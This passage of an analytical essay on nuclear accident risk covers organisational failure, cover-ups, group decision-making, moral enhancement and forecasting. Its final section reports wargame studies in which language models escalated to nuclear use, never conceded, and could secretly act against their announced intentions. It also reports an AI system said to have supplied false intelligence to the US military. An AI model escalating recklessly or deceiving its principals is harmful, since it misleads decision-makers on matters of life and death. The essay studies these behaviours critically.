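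Leveson and colleagues' most useful point for nuclear weapons is that designers choose how tightly to couple a system. A government can keep missiles ready to launch within minutes of a sensor report, which is tight coupling, or it can loosen the system by storing warheads separately. So Perrow's theory supports the conclusion that accidents are inevitable for as long as governments keep their forces tightly coupled. But one government cannot loosen the whole system alone. Paul Bracken, a political scientist quoted by the Council for a Livable World, described the American and Soviet warning systems as one tightly coupled system in which a disturbance in one part could grow as it spread. Each side watched the other's forces and raised its own readiness in response.

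### Sagan's test

Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). American nuclear forces should have been a favourable case for the optimists, since they had ample money, strict discipline and strong reasons to avoid an accident. According to UNESP's *Limites da Segurança*, a set of Brazilian lecture notes on the book, Sagan began by believing that a grave accident was very unlikely, that redundancy gave adequate protection and that organisations learned by trial and error. According to Purcell's review of the book, Sagan then examined the Cuban crisis, NORAD's warning system and the crash of a B-52 bomber near Thule in Greenland, and used the nuclear alert of 1973 to see what the military had learned.

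The Thule case is Sagan's best example of a safeguard that created a new danger. He summarises it in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (2003), a debate with Kenneth Waltz. The United States had a large radar at Thule to detect Soviet missiles. If the radar's communications went dead, commanders would not know whether the lines had failed or a Soviet bomb had destroyed the base, so NORAD installed sensors there to detect a nuclear explosion. Strategic Air Command wanted its own check and kept a B-52 circling overhead. The bomber belonged to the airborne alert force, so it carried thermonuclear bombs. By Sagan's account, nobody at headquarters considered that it might crash and that a bomb might go off. Such an accident would have cut off the radar, set off the sensors and ended contact with the bomber, just as a Soviet attack would have.

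In January 1968 a B-52 on this mission crashed near the base. The conventional explosives in its four bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion. Civilian leaders ended the airborne alert, and *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* dates the decision to the next day. But Strategic Air Command kept planning to fly armed bombers over Thule in future crises.

However, the patrol had also been useful. On 24 November 1961, every link between Strategic Air Command and the warning radars went dead at once. The routes were supposed to be independent, but they all ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated. Bomber crews across the country started their engines. According to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, commanders then reached a B-52 near Thule by radio, and its crew contacted the radar station and could report back. The patrol thus made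 up for another backup that had failed because of a hidden common fault. Whether the patrol made nuclear war less likely overall depends on how often each kind of event would have happened, which nobody has worked out.

Sagan later raised the same issue when he argued that more guards at nuclear plants might reduce security. If each guard has a one in a thousand chance of being a traitor, the chance of at least one traitor is about 1 percent in a force of ten and nearly 10 percent in a force of a hundred. In *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn agreed that extra guards could cause problems, including some that Sagan hadn't mentioned. But he replied that this was only a reason for managers to think carefully about how many guards to use, and that more guards could still bring a large benefit. His reply applies to nuclear safeguards generally, because Sagan proved that redundancy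 can backfire but not that it usually does.

### Why organisations fail to learn

Sagan was more pessimistic than Perrow because he added politics to the theory. Besides safety, people inside an organisation want promotion, bigger budgets or a quiet life. After an accident, senior officers have a reason to blame the operator, since this clears them of responsibility and is easier than changing the procedure. Operators know this and keep quiet about their mistakes. Strong discipline and loyalty, which the optimists count as strengths, can make a cover-up easier.

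He found this pattern during the Cuban crisis. At Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, officers rigged their new Minuteman missiles so that they could launch them on their own, a serious violation of the safety rules. When investigators came, somebody altered the evidence to keep higher authorities from finding out. On 28 October, NORAD heard that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. Officers learned that the report was false only when nothing exploded. A radar operator had run a test tape that simulated an attack.

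Sagan says the military did not change the relevant procedures after these incidents and repeated some of the same risky operations in the 1973 alert. In 1979, seventeen years after the Tampa alarm, a training tape again put a simulated attack on NORAD's screens.

This time NORAD did learn, and it built a test facility separate from the live warning system. The main difference seems to have been publicity. The press reported the 1979 alarm almost at once, and the Soviet leadership complained to Washington, as documents from the National Security Archive show. Two senators investigated after further alarms in 1980. The Tampa alarm had stayed secret, so nobody outside the command could ask what had been done about it.

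Secrecy also hides how often accidents happen. The Pentagon officially recognises 32 "Broken Arrows", its term for the worst accidents with nuclear weapons. The journalist Eric Schlosser, who obtained declassified accident reports, thinks the true number is probably in the hundreds, according to Drollette's *Introduction* (2023) to an issue of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on near misses. An engineer who estimates a failure rate from the official list may therefore underestimate it by a factor of ten. Part of the gap exists because the Pentagon puts some similar accidents into other categories.

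Defenders of the system can reasonably ask why none of these failures led to a nuclear explosion. Leveson and colleagues say that readers can take Sagan's near misses as proof of either luck or a robust defence, and that neither theory specifies what evidence would refute it. Sagan himself gave the armed forces a good deal of credit. Politicians had demanded that the forces always be able to strike, at any hour and even after a devastating attack, yet never have a serious accident. Milan's *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* reproduces the closing passage, in which Sagan concludes that the forces were less successful than people thought, but had "more success than we should have reasonably expected".

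He was gloomier about newer nuclear states. He expected them to have less money for safety devices, and their programmes to be too secret for outsiders to criticise. With neighbouring enemies, they would also have only minutes to check a warning, right from the start. He thought their good record was probably "the lull before the storm". Waltz answered that a government with a few precious weapons has every incentive to look after them.

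More than two decades later, no catastrophic nuclear accident in India, Pakistan or North Korea has come to light, which favours Waltz so far. But in March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan. It killed nobody, and Pakistan did not retaliate. India took two days to admit the mistake publicly and later dismissed three officers. The incident fits what Sagan would expect, including blame falling on officers well below the top.

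### Do groups judge better than individuals?

Most important nuclear decisions involve a small group of advisers, at least when there is time to call one. In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), the psychologist Irving Janis gave the classic account of how such groups go wrong. Members of a close-knit group value agreement and approval, so they keep their doubts to themselves, take silence for consent and put pressure on anybody who dissents. His main example was the failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. The historian Arthur Schlesinger, who worked in Kennedy's White House, later reproached himself for saying so little in the meetings that approved it.

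Janis used Kennedy's team in the Cuban missile crisis as his example of a group that had learned. Kennedy stayed away from some meetings so that people would speak freely, brought in outside experts and encouraged his advisers to attack each other's plans. These changes probably helped. But the tapes of the meetings, which Janis did not have, show that the group misread Khrushchev's motives, so a group can avoid the faults that Janis described and still be wrong. Laboratory tests of groupthink have also given mixed results.

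*Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) reports three large experiments on hawkish biases of the kind that Kahneman and Renshon described. Groups showed these biases about as strongly as individuals did. Having a leader rather than deciding as equals made no significant difference, and mixed groups did about as well as uniform ones. Carly Wayne, one of the researchers, said in Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022) that the work challenges the idea of groups as a panacea. Joshua Kertzer added that group deliberation would probably not have made Putin less willing to take military risks after the invasion of Ukraine went badly. This extrapolates from the experiments, whose participants were not officials and were not deciding about a real war.

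Shared errors limit how much a larger group can improve on its members' judgement. Suppose each of eleven advisers is wrong 30 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only about 8 percent of the time. Now suppose that half of each adviser's errors come from one faulty intelligence report that misleads them all. The majority is then wrong about 16 percent of the time, and adding more advisers cannot bring the figure below 15 percent. Encouraging dissent, as Janis recommended, helps only if someone in the group does not share the error.

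The choice of advisers also matters. Kertzer and other researchers collected 2,881 foreign policy deliberations between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988, and used machine learning to estimate how hawkish each of 1,073 officials was. They argue that advisers' attitudes to force shape what the state does, even though the president makes the decision (abstract, Center for Political Studies, 2022). They found that aggressive choices became more likely as hawks came to dominate a discussion, whatever the president's own views.

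Deliberation does help under some conditions. It can bring out facts that only one member knows. Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, told Kennedy on 27 October 1962 that Khrushchev might settle if he could say he had saved Cuba from invasion, and Thompson was right. A leader who knows enough to question the advice also helps. *No Substitute for Experience* (2017) compares the American wars against Iraq in 1991 and 2003, when two presidents relied on many of the same advisers. George H. W. Bush, who had far more experience of foreign policy than George W. Bush, was better able to monitor them. Members also have to speak before they hear what everyone else thinks. Otherwise, as *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* points out, they may follow the group into a more extreme position.

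A conference about incoming missiles meets few of these conditions. The participants all look at the same sensor data and have little time to argue. In this case an institution helps mostly through work it did earlier, such as building a second sensor that does not share the first one's faults.

### Near misses and slow repairs

Organisations could learn from near misses without suffering a disaster, but Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, who study how people manage risk, found in 2008 that people often learn the wrong lesson. In one experiment, participants judged space mission managers who had all made the same decisions. They rated a manager whose mission had escaped failure by luck almost as highly as one whose mission had gone smoothly, and well above one whose mission had failed. In another, participants had to choose whether to drive a Mars rover through a dangerous dust storm. Everybody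 had the same figure for the chance of damage, but those who knew that the rover had come through earlier storms were more likely to drive on, because the earlier escapes had made that chance feel smaller.

NASA had made a similar error with the Space Shuttle. The seals on its booster rockets had shown damage on earlier flights without causing a disaster, and each joint had a second seal as a backup. Leveson and colleagues say that confidence in the backup helped persuade managers to launch *Challenger* in cold weather in 1986. Both seals failed together, and the seven astronauts died.

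In later experiments with Matthew Cronin, Dillon and Tinsley found that the effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. Those who see it as a disaster that did not happen take more risks, and those who see it as a disaster that almost happened take more precautions. Kennedy and Khrushchev clearly saw the Cuban crisis in the second way. Within a year they had set up a direct line between their capitals and signed a treaty that banned most nuclear tests. If officials come to believe that the system has always worked, they may lose the caution that made it work. Chatham House warns of the same complacency about the safety of nuclear weapons. But some escapes are good evidence that a safeguard works, so it would also be a mistake for officials to become more cautious after every one.

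Even when engineers recognise a fault, repairs can take years. In January 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two hydrogen bombs. A safety engineer at Sandia, the laboratory that did much of the weapons' engineering, later judged that one simple switch had prevented one of them from exploding. In the 1970s Sandia developed much safer designs, and in 1974 one of its vice-presidents warned the government that some older weapons might detonate in an accident such as a fire. The air force nevertheless kept one type, a short-range missile, on bombers parked at the ends of runways until 1990.

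Military organisations have also been slow to protect their own forces, and in both the United States and China the correction came from outside the service that had made the mistake. In the 1950s Strategic Air Command planned to respond to a crisis by sending its bombers to bases near the Soviet Union, where a surprise attack could have destroyed them. Civilian analysts at the RAND Corporation pointed this out, met resistance, and got the plan changed by going over the heads of the officers responsible. Navy leaders did not want the submarine missiles that later became the safest part of the American deterrent, because they feared the missiles would take money from their other ships. Sagan describes both American cases in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, and adds that China's missile forces began to use effective camouflage and caves only after Mao Zedong approved a weapons institute's report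 in 1975.

Launch on warning is the most important example of institutional inertia. It arose from fear of a massive surprise attack by the Soviet Union, which ceased to exist in 1991. President George H. W. Bush took American bombers off alert that year, which shows that a president can change alert levels quickly. Yet the United States still keeps about 400 land-based missiles ready to launch within minutes, and Russia keeps many of its own ready too. George W. Bush and Barack Obama both criticised this readiness while running for president but left it largely in place once elected. In 2013 Obama told the Pentagon to reduce the role of launch under attack in its planning, but he kept the option.

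This may be more than inertia. Obama's officials reviewed the alert levels in 2010 and kept them, partly because they worried, as Schelling had, that a rush to put missiles back on alert could make a crisis worse. But that worry is a better reason to be careful about how to lower readiness than to keep a ten-minute deadline that, on McNamara's account, deterrence does not require.

### What states have got right

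Failures are often better documented than successes, but governments have had some large successes. During the Cuban crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to send and translate, and Khrushchev broadcast one of his replies over Moscow radio to save time. The direct line opened in 1963, and the two governments used it during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967 to explain what their fleets were doing. The line cost very little and removed a known cause of misunderstanding. Such a line works only if the other side is willing to answer, and in February 2023, after American fighters shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

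Coded locks on warheads are an even better example of judgement, because the United States adopted them without waiting for a disaster. In December 1960 members of Congress toured bases in Europe and saw allied aircraft carrying American bombs, guarded by a lone American sentry. Scientists at the weapons laboratories proposed a lock that would keep a bomb from working without a code, and Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe in June 1962. The military services were less enthusiastic. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, said that Strategic Air Command set the codes on its Minuteman missiles to all zeros for years to avoid delaying a launch. The air force has denied this. The navy's submarine missiles did not get a comparable control until the 1990s.

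The world's stock of nuclear warheads reached about 70,000 in 1986. By January 2025 it had fallen by more than four fifths, to about 12,200, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Part of this fall was due to the collapse of the Soviet Union rather than good judgement, but the first treaty to abolish a whole class of nuclear missiles dates from 1987, while the Cold War was still on. Smaller arsenals reduce the harm a war could do more clearly than the chance of one, because a false alarm can start a war as easily with 4,000 warheads as with 30,000. The governments that made these cuts were also correcting their own excess, since 70,000 warheads were far more than deterrence could have required.

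In March 1963 Kennedy warned that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers. There are nine today. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons left on their soil. Sweden, Argentina, Brazil, South Korea and Taiwan all stopped programmes or plans that might have led to a bomb. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, inspections, American security guarantees and pressure all played some part. Kennedy's figure was a fear rather than a careful forecast, so only part of the gap between it and nine counts as success. But the restraint was clearly real, because so many governments had the means to build a bomb and held back.

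States have also upheld the norm against using nuclear weapons, which Schelling partly credited for the good record since 1945. In November 2022, during the nuclear scare over Ukraine, G20 leaders declared the use or threat of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". China and India joined the declaration, though both had refused to condemn the invasion. The norm has never been tested in the hardest case, when a nuclear-armed government is about to lose a war it considers vital.

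States have managed other global dangers too. Drollette points to the Montreal Protocol, under which governments phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The atmospheric scientist Susan Solomon thinks that without it, an ozone hole would have covered nearly the whole planet by 2050. But these chemicals were easier to give up than nuclear weapons, because a handful of companies made them and could sell substitutes, and because no country hoped to gain an advantage over its enemies by keeping them.

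These achievements are strong evidence against a crude version of the fourth premise, because they show that institutions can notice a danger and reduce it, sometimes before anyone dies. But the pessimistic argument fails only if institutions also keep the danger low.

### Do the successes last?

The record of arms control is discouraging on this point. The United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles ended in 2019, after years of American complaints that Russia was violating it. Inspections under New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered in September 2025 to observe its main limits for another year, but the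 two countries did not agree on a successor. No agreed limit now applies to the two largest arsenals, for the first time since the early 1970s apart from some gaps between treaties when both sides informally observed limits.

The treaty's expiry does not mean an immediate arms race, because new missiles take years to build and both countries' programmes are over budget or behind schedule. But each country has thousands of warheads in storage and could load some onto its existing missiles far faster than it could build new missiles. Inspectors can no longer count the warheads on the missiles, so each side's military planners will have to guess at the other's numbers, and they tend to assume the worst when they are unsure.

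Russia and the United States still held nearly nine tenths of the world's warheads in January 2025. China's arsenal is growing fastest. It had about 600 warheads then, roughly double its number at the start of the decade, and the Pentagon expects it to have more than 1,000 by 2030. No treaty has limited China's arsenal, and its leaders have long said they will not negotiate limits while the other two countries have several times as many weapons. American planners now worry about deterring two large rivals at once. If the United States responds by adding warheads, Russia and China will have a reason to do the same.

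The remaining safeguards have lasted better than the treaties. The locks are built into the weapons, and nobody has a strong motive to remove them. The direct line still exists. The Non-Proliferation Treaty remains in force, though its members failed to agree on a final document at their reviews in 2015 and 2022. Physical devices and habits that take little effort seem to survive bad relations. Agreements that require two rivals to trust each other's numbers tend to fail when relations are worst, which is also when they would be most useful.

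### Has accidental war become less likely?

There is a good case that the risk of a nuclear accident or mistaken launch has fallen, whatever has happened to the treaties. Bombers no longer circle in the air carrying hydrogen bombs, a practice that caused several of the worst accidents. The Pentagon's official list of serious nuclear weapons accidents, known as Broken Arrows, has no entry after 1980. Many warheads now use explosives that fire or impact will hardly ever set off. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to notify each other of missile tests. Operators have decades of experience with false alarms, and far fewer missiles stand ready to launch than in the 1980s. Early warning was also a new technology when the moon triggered a false alarm at the Greenland radar in 1960, and new technologies usually have the most faults.

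The evidence is much stronger for accidents with the weapons themselves than for war through a false warning. Researchers learned of several of the worst incidents of 1962 only decades later, so the small number of known incidents since the 1990s may partly reflect files that are still closed. Improvement has not been steady. Russia's early-warning satellites decayed after the Soviet collapse, and for a time around 2015 Russia had none working and relied on radar alone. In 2024 Ukrainian drones struck two of its early-warning radar sites, in a war unrelated to missile warning.

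Modern warning networks are also more complicated than those of 1980. They combine far more sensors and software, which helps operators cross-check a report but creates more interactions that nobody has foreseen. The Pentagon says China is building satellites and radars that would let it launch on warning. Chinese officers will have to learn to tell a real attack from a fault, as American and Soviet officers did in the 1960s. They may have to do so during a conventional war over Taiwan, while American missiles are landing on the Chinese mainland. With three large powers ready to launch on warning, three pairs of rivals can set off each other's alerts, up from one.

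Worse politics can cancel out the gains from better equipment. Suppose nearly all the danger from false alarms comes in periods of extreme tension, which used to make up 1 percent of the time. If engineers cut the rate of false alarms by 90 percent but the tense periods grow to 5 percent of the time, the yearly risk only halves. If they grow to 10 percent, the risk does not fall at all. False alarms have probably become rarer since the Cold War, but since 2022 the wars in Ukraine and Iran, the fighting between India and Pakistan and the end of most dialogue between Washington and Moscow have made tense periods more common.

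## Can the weaknesses in human judgement be remedied?

Coded locks, direct lines and treaties do not change the people who use them. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu think that people will have to change too. In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), they argue that human moral psychology evolved for life in small groups and cannot safely cope with modern technology. They want scientists to research moral bioenhancement, the use of drugs, genetic changes and other biological means to make people more moral.

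### A mind made for small groups

For most of history, people lived in groups small enough for everybody to know each other, and their tools affected only their immediate surroundings. Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, suggest that human morality is still adapted to those conditions. People care much more about relatives and friends than about strangers, and more about the near future than the distant one. In the mid-twentieth century, a few states gained the power to destroy the world, and this century perhaps millions of people will gain it. Even if only a tiny fraction of people wanted to use that power, a population of billions would contain some of them. Moral education has improved people little since Confucius and Socrates, so Persson and Savulescu consider the search for biological methods of moral improvement urgent.

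Persson and Savulescu also argue that doing harm is easier than doing good. Most drivers could kill several people today by steering into a crowd, but few will ever have the chance to save as many. The philosopher John Harris called this premise absurd. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, Harris (2010) gives the example of a passenger who overpowered a man with a bomb on a flight to Detroit in 2009 and probably saved all 290 people on board. Persson and Savulescu reply that a rescuer, unlike a killer, has to come across a threat that they can stop. Their argument is stronger than Harris's, because one act could end all worthwhile life on earth but none could guarantee that such life continues forever.

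Still, how easily people can do harm is a poor predictor of how often they do it. Hardly any drivers kill on purpose, though nearly all of them could. Persson and Savulescu themselves point out that laws and security measures discourage pilots, doctors and chefs from harming the people whose lives depend on them.

Two other philosophers, Russell Powell and Allen Buchanan, put more faith in such institutions. They liken hostility towards outsiders to the armour that some water fleas grow only if they detect a predator's chemicals. On this view, people become more inclusive when disease, scarcity and conflict recede, so social reform can achieve most of what Persson and Savulescu hope to achieve through biology. Persson and Savulescu (2017), in *Moral Hard‐Wiring and Moral Enhancement*, answer that this explains only part of human partiality, since no social reform is likely to make parents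 care as much about other people's children as about their own. They concede that social and cultural methods may be the most important, and describe their own proposal as cautious.

There is good evidence that moral progress can happen without biological changes. Persson and Savulescu cite Steven Pinker's estimate that twentieth-century wars would have killed two billion people, rather than 100 million, if they had been as deadly as those of a typical tribal society. But the water-flea theory is less reassuring about nuclear weapons, because it implies that an outside threat such as a nuclear crisis should make people less tolerant again. Decades of growing tolerance may therefore be a poor guide to how leaders would feel in such a crisis.

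### Freedom, feasibility and who would choose

Harris's best-known objection is about freedom. He argues that there is no virtue in doing what one must, and quotes God's description of man in Milton's *Paradise Lost* as "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Persson and Savulescu reply that if people can be free even when prior causes fully determine their choices, a treatment that leads them to do what they think is good takes no freedom away. If freedom instead requires undetermined choices, they argue, no treatment can be fully effective, and people remain free to do wrong.

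The second half of this reply protects freedom but weakens the remedy. If one person in ten million would destroy civilisation given the means, a population of eight billion would include about 800 such people, and a treatment that worked on 99 percent of them would leave eight. The treatment would also have to reach nearly everybody, including people who did not want it. In a 2008 paper that Harris quotes, Persson and Savulescu accepted that safe and effective moral enhancement should be compulsory. Compulsory treatment would restrict people's freedom whether or not determinism is true.

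No treatment for improving people's moral dispositions exists. Persson and Savulescu wrote in 2008 that treating moral dispositions was possible "only to a very small extent", and in 2011 that finding the techniques might well take too long. Harris doubts that a drug could ever reduce an aversion to other races without also reducing an aversion to murderers and torturers. *On the use of evolutionary mismatch theories in debating human prosociality* argues that what matters is whether a disposition is undesirable and whether it can change, not how it evolved.

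Another problem is that people with today's flaws would decide which traits to enhance, who should be treated first and whether the treatment had worked. People who favour their own group might choose to strengthen loyalty rather than concern for everyone, and no government would want its officers to be gentler than the enemy's. This objection is not decisive, because flawed people have often accepted restraints on themselves, such as the coded locks on warheads. But a lock does little to weaken a country against its rivals, whereas a less aggressive army might put it at a disadvantage.

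Even a successful treatment might not address the main nuclear danger. At NORAD in 1979 and on the submarine B-59, the danger was that people would misread what was happening; nobody seems to have wanted to destroy the world. Persson and Savulescu agree that incompetence is also a danger, and claim only that moral enhancement is necessary, not sufficient. Greater concern for distant strangers would probably help leaders take civilian deaths more seriously, but strengthening other moral feelings could make matters worse. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that the desire to protect troops or punish an aggressor can make a nuclear strike seem virtuous.

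Moral enhancement would also have to keep improving. Persson and Savulescu say that the power of technology is growing exponentially, so a single improvement in character, however large, would eventually fall behind.

### Training and keeping score

Correcting one habit of thought is much easier than changing someone's character. Friedman tested a way to reduce overconfidence in his survey of national security officials, who were badly overconfident. Before the survey began, he gave a random group of them material explaining that earlier participants had been overconfident, with a graph of their errors. They spent an average of two minutes reading it. The 689 officials who received the material had an average error score of 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the 643 who did not, a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation. According to *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, 91 percent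 of the improvement came from officials attaching less certainty to their answers.

This is a good result for two minutes of training, but the trained officials would still have done better by always answering 50 percent, which scores 0.25. Each official took only one survey, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted. Friedman cites two longer courses that also improved accuracy: an hour of online training and a set of six videos for intelligence analysts.

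General caution could even be the wrong lesson for officers who assess missile warnings. Friedman advises officials to treat a claim that seems unlikely as closer to 40 percent likely than 10 percent. That advice suits his survey, but every warning of a nuclear attack so far has been false. An officer who raised a low estimate towards 50 percent would be making a dangerous mistake. Warning crews need to learn the base rate of false alarms as well as modesty about their own judgement.

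Forecasting tournaments offer practice and feedback over a longer period. The Good Judgment Project recruited more than 2,000 people, who made nearly a million forecasts about international politics. When they gave an outcome a 95 percent chance, it happened about 85 percent of the time. The figure for Friedman's officials was 62 percent, although they answered different questions. The project also ran a randomised test of the hour-long training and found that it made forecasters significantly more accurate.

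Tournaments also make people use numbers, which prevents some misunderstandings. In 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff gave the Bay of Pigs invasion a 30 percent chance of success, but told Kennedy that it had "a fair chance". Williams and colleagues note that he reportedly took this to mean the odds were good.

Forecasting tournaments can score predictions of the events that lead to a nuclear crisis, such as whether an invasion will succeed quickly, though they cannot test forecasts of nuclear war. A leader who had seen an honest record of how often similar predictions were right might not start a war that would later turn nuclear.

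Training mostly lowers the risk once, and governments must repeat it as officials retire to keep that gain. Scoring forecasts for accuracy could keep lowering the risk, because forecasters can learn from each year's errors, but few governments have tried it. Every group in Friedman's study said this kind of feedback was new to them, and American intelligence agencies have traditionally resisted collecting the data because it could expose analysts to excessive criticism.

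### Six policies

Williams and colleagues asked participants in their 2024 survey about six policies for reducing nuclear risk. The table shows the share of experts who thought each policy would lower the risk and the median estimates of the chance that governments would adopt it.

| Policy | Experts who thought it would lower the risk | Chance of adoption, experts | Chance of adoption, superforecasters |
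|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis communications network | 89 percent | 15 percent | 10 percent |
| Fail-safe reviews | 78 percent | 15 percent | 7 percent |
| Assessment of AI risks | 78 percent | 20 percent | 9 percent |
| End of the US president's sole authority to launch | 64 percent | 10 percent | 4 percent |
| Ratification of the treaty banning nuclear tests | 61 percent | 6.5 percent | 5 percent |
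| A treaty to stop making material for bombs | 58 percent | 5 percent | 5 percent |

Experts and superforecasters both clearly favoured the first two, the network and the fail-safe reviews. The network would give the leaders of all nuclear-armed states a secure line to one another. In a fail-safe review, a government checks its own forces for ways a false alarm, fault or human error could lead to nuclear use, and plans how to prevent them. The median expert thought that the network would cut the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by 25 percent and that the reviews would cut it by 20 percent. The median superforecaster estimated 15 and 10 percent.

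These figures are opinions about policies that nobody has tried in this form. Some participants pointed out that states have not always used the hotlines they already have, and that North Korea and Israel would be unlikely to conduct reviews. The policies also might not be adopted, and a 15 percent chance of adopting a policy that cuts the risk by a quarter lowers the expected risk by less than 4 percent. The experts thought $500 million of campaigning would raise the chance of adoption to 25 percent for the network and 30 percent for the reviews.

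With all six policies in place, the median expert thought the risk would halve. But after a single halving, the risk would still accumulate over the long term. At the median expert's yearly risk of about 0.24 percent, the chance of catastrophe within 500 years is 70 percent. Halving the yearly risk once would reduce that to 45 percent. If the yearly risk fell steadily, halving every 50 years, the chance of catastrophe would never exceed 16 percent, however long the period.

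Of the six policies, fail-safe reviews are the most likely to keep reducing the risk, if governments repeat them. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* describes them as independent and periodic. They need to be repeated because new equipment brings new faults, and the reviewers need to be independent because officers have hidden mistakes from investigators, as they did at Malmstrom in 1962. Even then, the risk falls only if the reviewers remove dangers faster than new technology and worse politics add them.

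### More people and more time

Ending the American president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons was the most divisive of the six policies. Most experts thought it would help, but 8 percent thought it would increase the risk, and on average the experts ranked it last. The critics argued that it would slow the response in a crisis and make deterrence less credible.

The proposals vary in how much they would slow a decision. In 2016 Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu introduced a bill to forbid a nuclear first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike. In 2018 the political scientist Richard Betts and the law professor Matthew Waxman proposed a milder rule, under which the secretary of defense would have to certify before a first strike that the order really came from the president, and the attorney general that it was legal. The critics'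 objections are weaker against these proposals than against requiring a second person's consent after a warning of incoming missiles, because a president considering a first strike usually has time to consult.

A second person would help most if the president were impulsive, ill or drunk. Schlesinger, Nixon's defense secretary, later said he had told the military in the last days of Nixon's presidency to check with him before acting on any unusual order from the White House. This safeguard was improvised and legally doubtful, and it depended on who was defense secretary. A formal rule would be more reliable. A second person would help less in a convincing false alarm, because both people would be looking at the same evidence.

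More time to decide would help with false alarms. If the United States gave up launch on warning, a false warning alone could not lead a president to launch. This would remove one route to war rather than just make it less likely. But it would not prevent deliberate escalation, and a later president could reverse the policy.

The way advisers present the options matters too. Weiner found that more people refrained from launching when the list included not launching, and adding that line to a president's briefing would be easy. Adding more nuclear options could make a launch more likely. Slovic and Lin object to a Pentagon review that aims to give the president more nuclear options in a crisis. In Slovic's experiment on a war with Iran, offering the larger strike made the smaller one look like a lesser evil.

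### Could AI judge better?

Machines do not get tired or frightened, so they might seem well suited to advising leaders in a crisis, or even to deciding for them. But seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and the United States and China said so jointly in 2024.

But an AI system can influence a decision without making it. In *AI and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin (2025) asks what it means to keep a human "in the loop" if everything the president knows comes from screens that an AI model controls. Keating (2026) takes a similar view in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, written after CNN reported that an AI system had produced false intelligence for the American military during the war with Iran.

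More accurate information would not solve the whole problem. Slovic and Lin note that psychic numbing appeared in the Iran experiment even though participants had explicit casualty figures. They also imagine an AI system that correctly detects mobile missile launchers moving during a military exercise, and a worried official who sees this as a sign of hostile intent. AI also supplies reports faster than people can absorb them, so officials may have less time to think even when every report is true. McDermott adds in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* that models built from human material often magnify human biases.

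An AI adviser could still be worth having if its own judgement were good, and researchers have begun to test this. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier study in which five language models responded to a simulated 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to starting a conflict. All five were prone to sudden escalation, even to the use of nuclear weapons.

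Payne (2026) ran a more elaborate test in *AI Arms and Influence*. Three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers in 21 games with 329 turns in all. On each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a side's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that side knew.

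Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when an accident made an already extreme choice worse. No model made a concession, although eight of the available actions were concessions. The most conciliatory action any model took was to return to the starting position. Kennedy and Khrushchev ended the Cuban missile crisis with concessions on both sides, so an adviser that never recommends concessions misses an important way to end a crisis.

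GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. Without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 percent of the time and lost every game against the other models. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75 percent of its matches against the other models. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadlines may not explain the whole change. But the result is a reason to doubt that machines are immune to the time pressure that makes human decisions worse.

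*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a larger and simpler test. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and how they described the danger, and gave each version to eight models five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using conventional or nuclear force.

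The models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 percent of their answers, depending on the model, but chose to use them in fewer than 2 percent. When asked the same question five times, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43 percent of cases, and in 24 percent it recommended both nuclear and non-nuclear options. Gemini was the most consistent model, but it also recommended nuclear use most often. The models chose nuclear options in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States, although Jensen and colleagues note that some of this difference may reflect the countries' real strategies.

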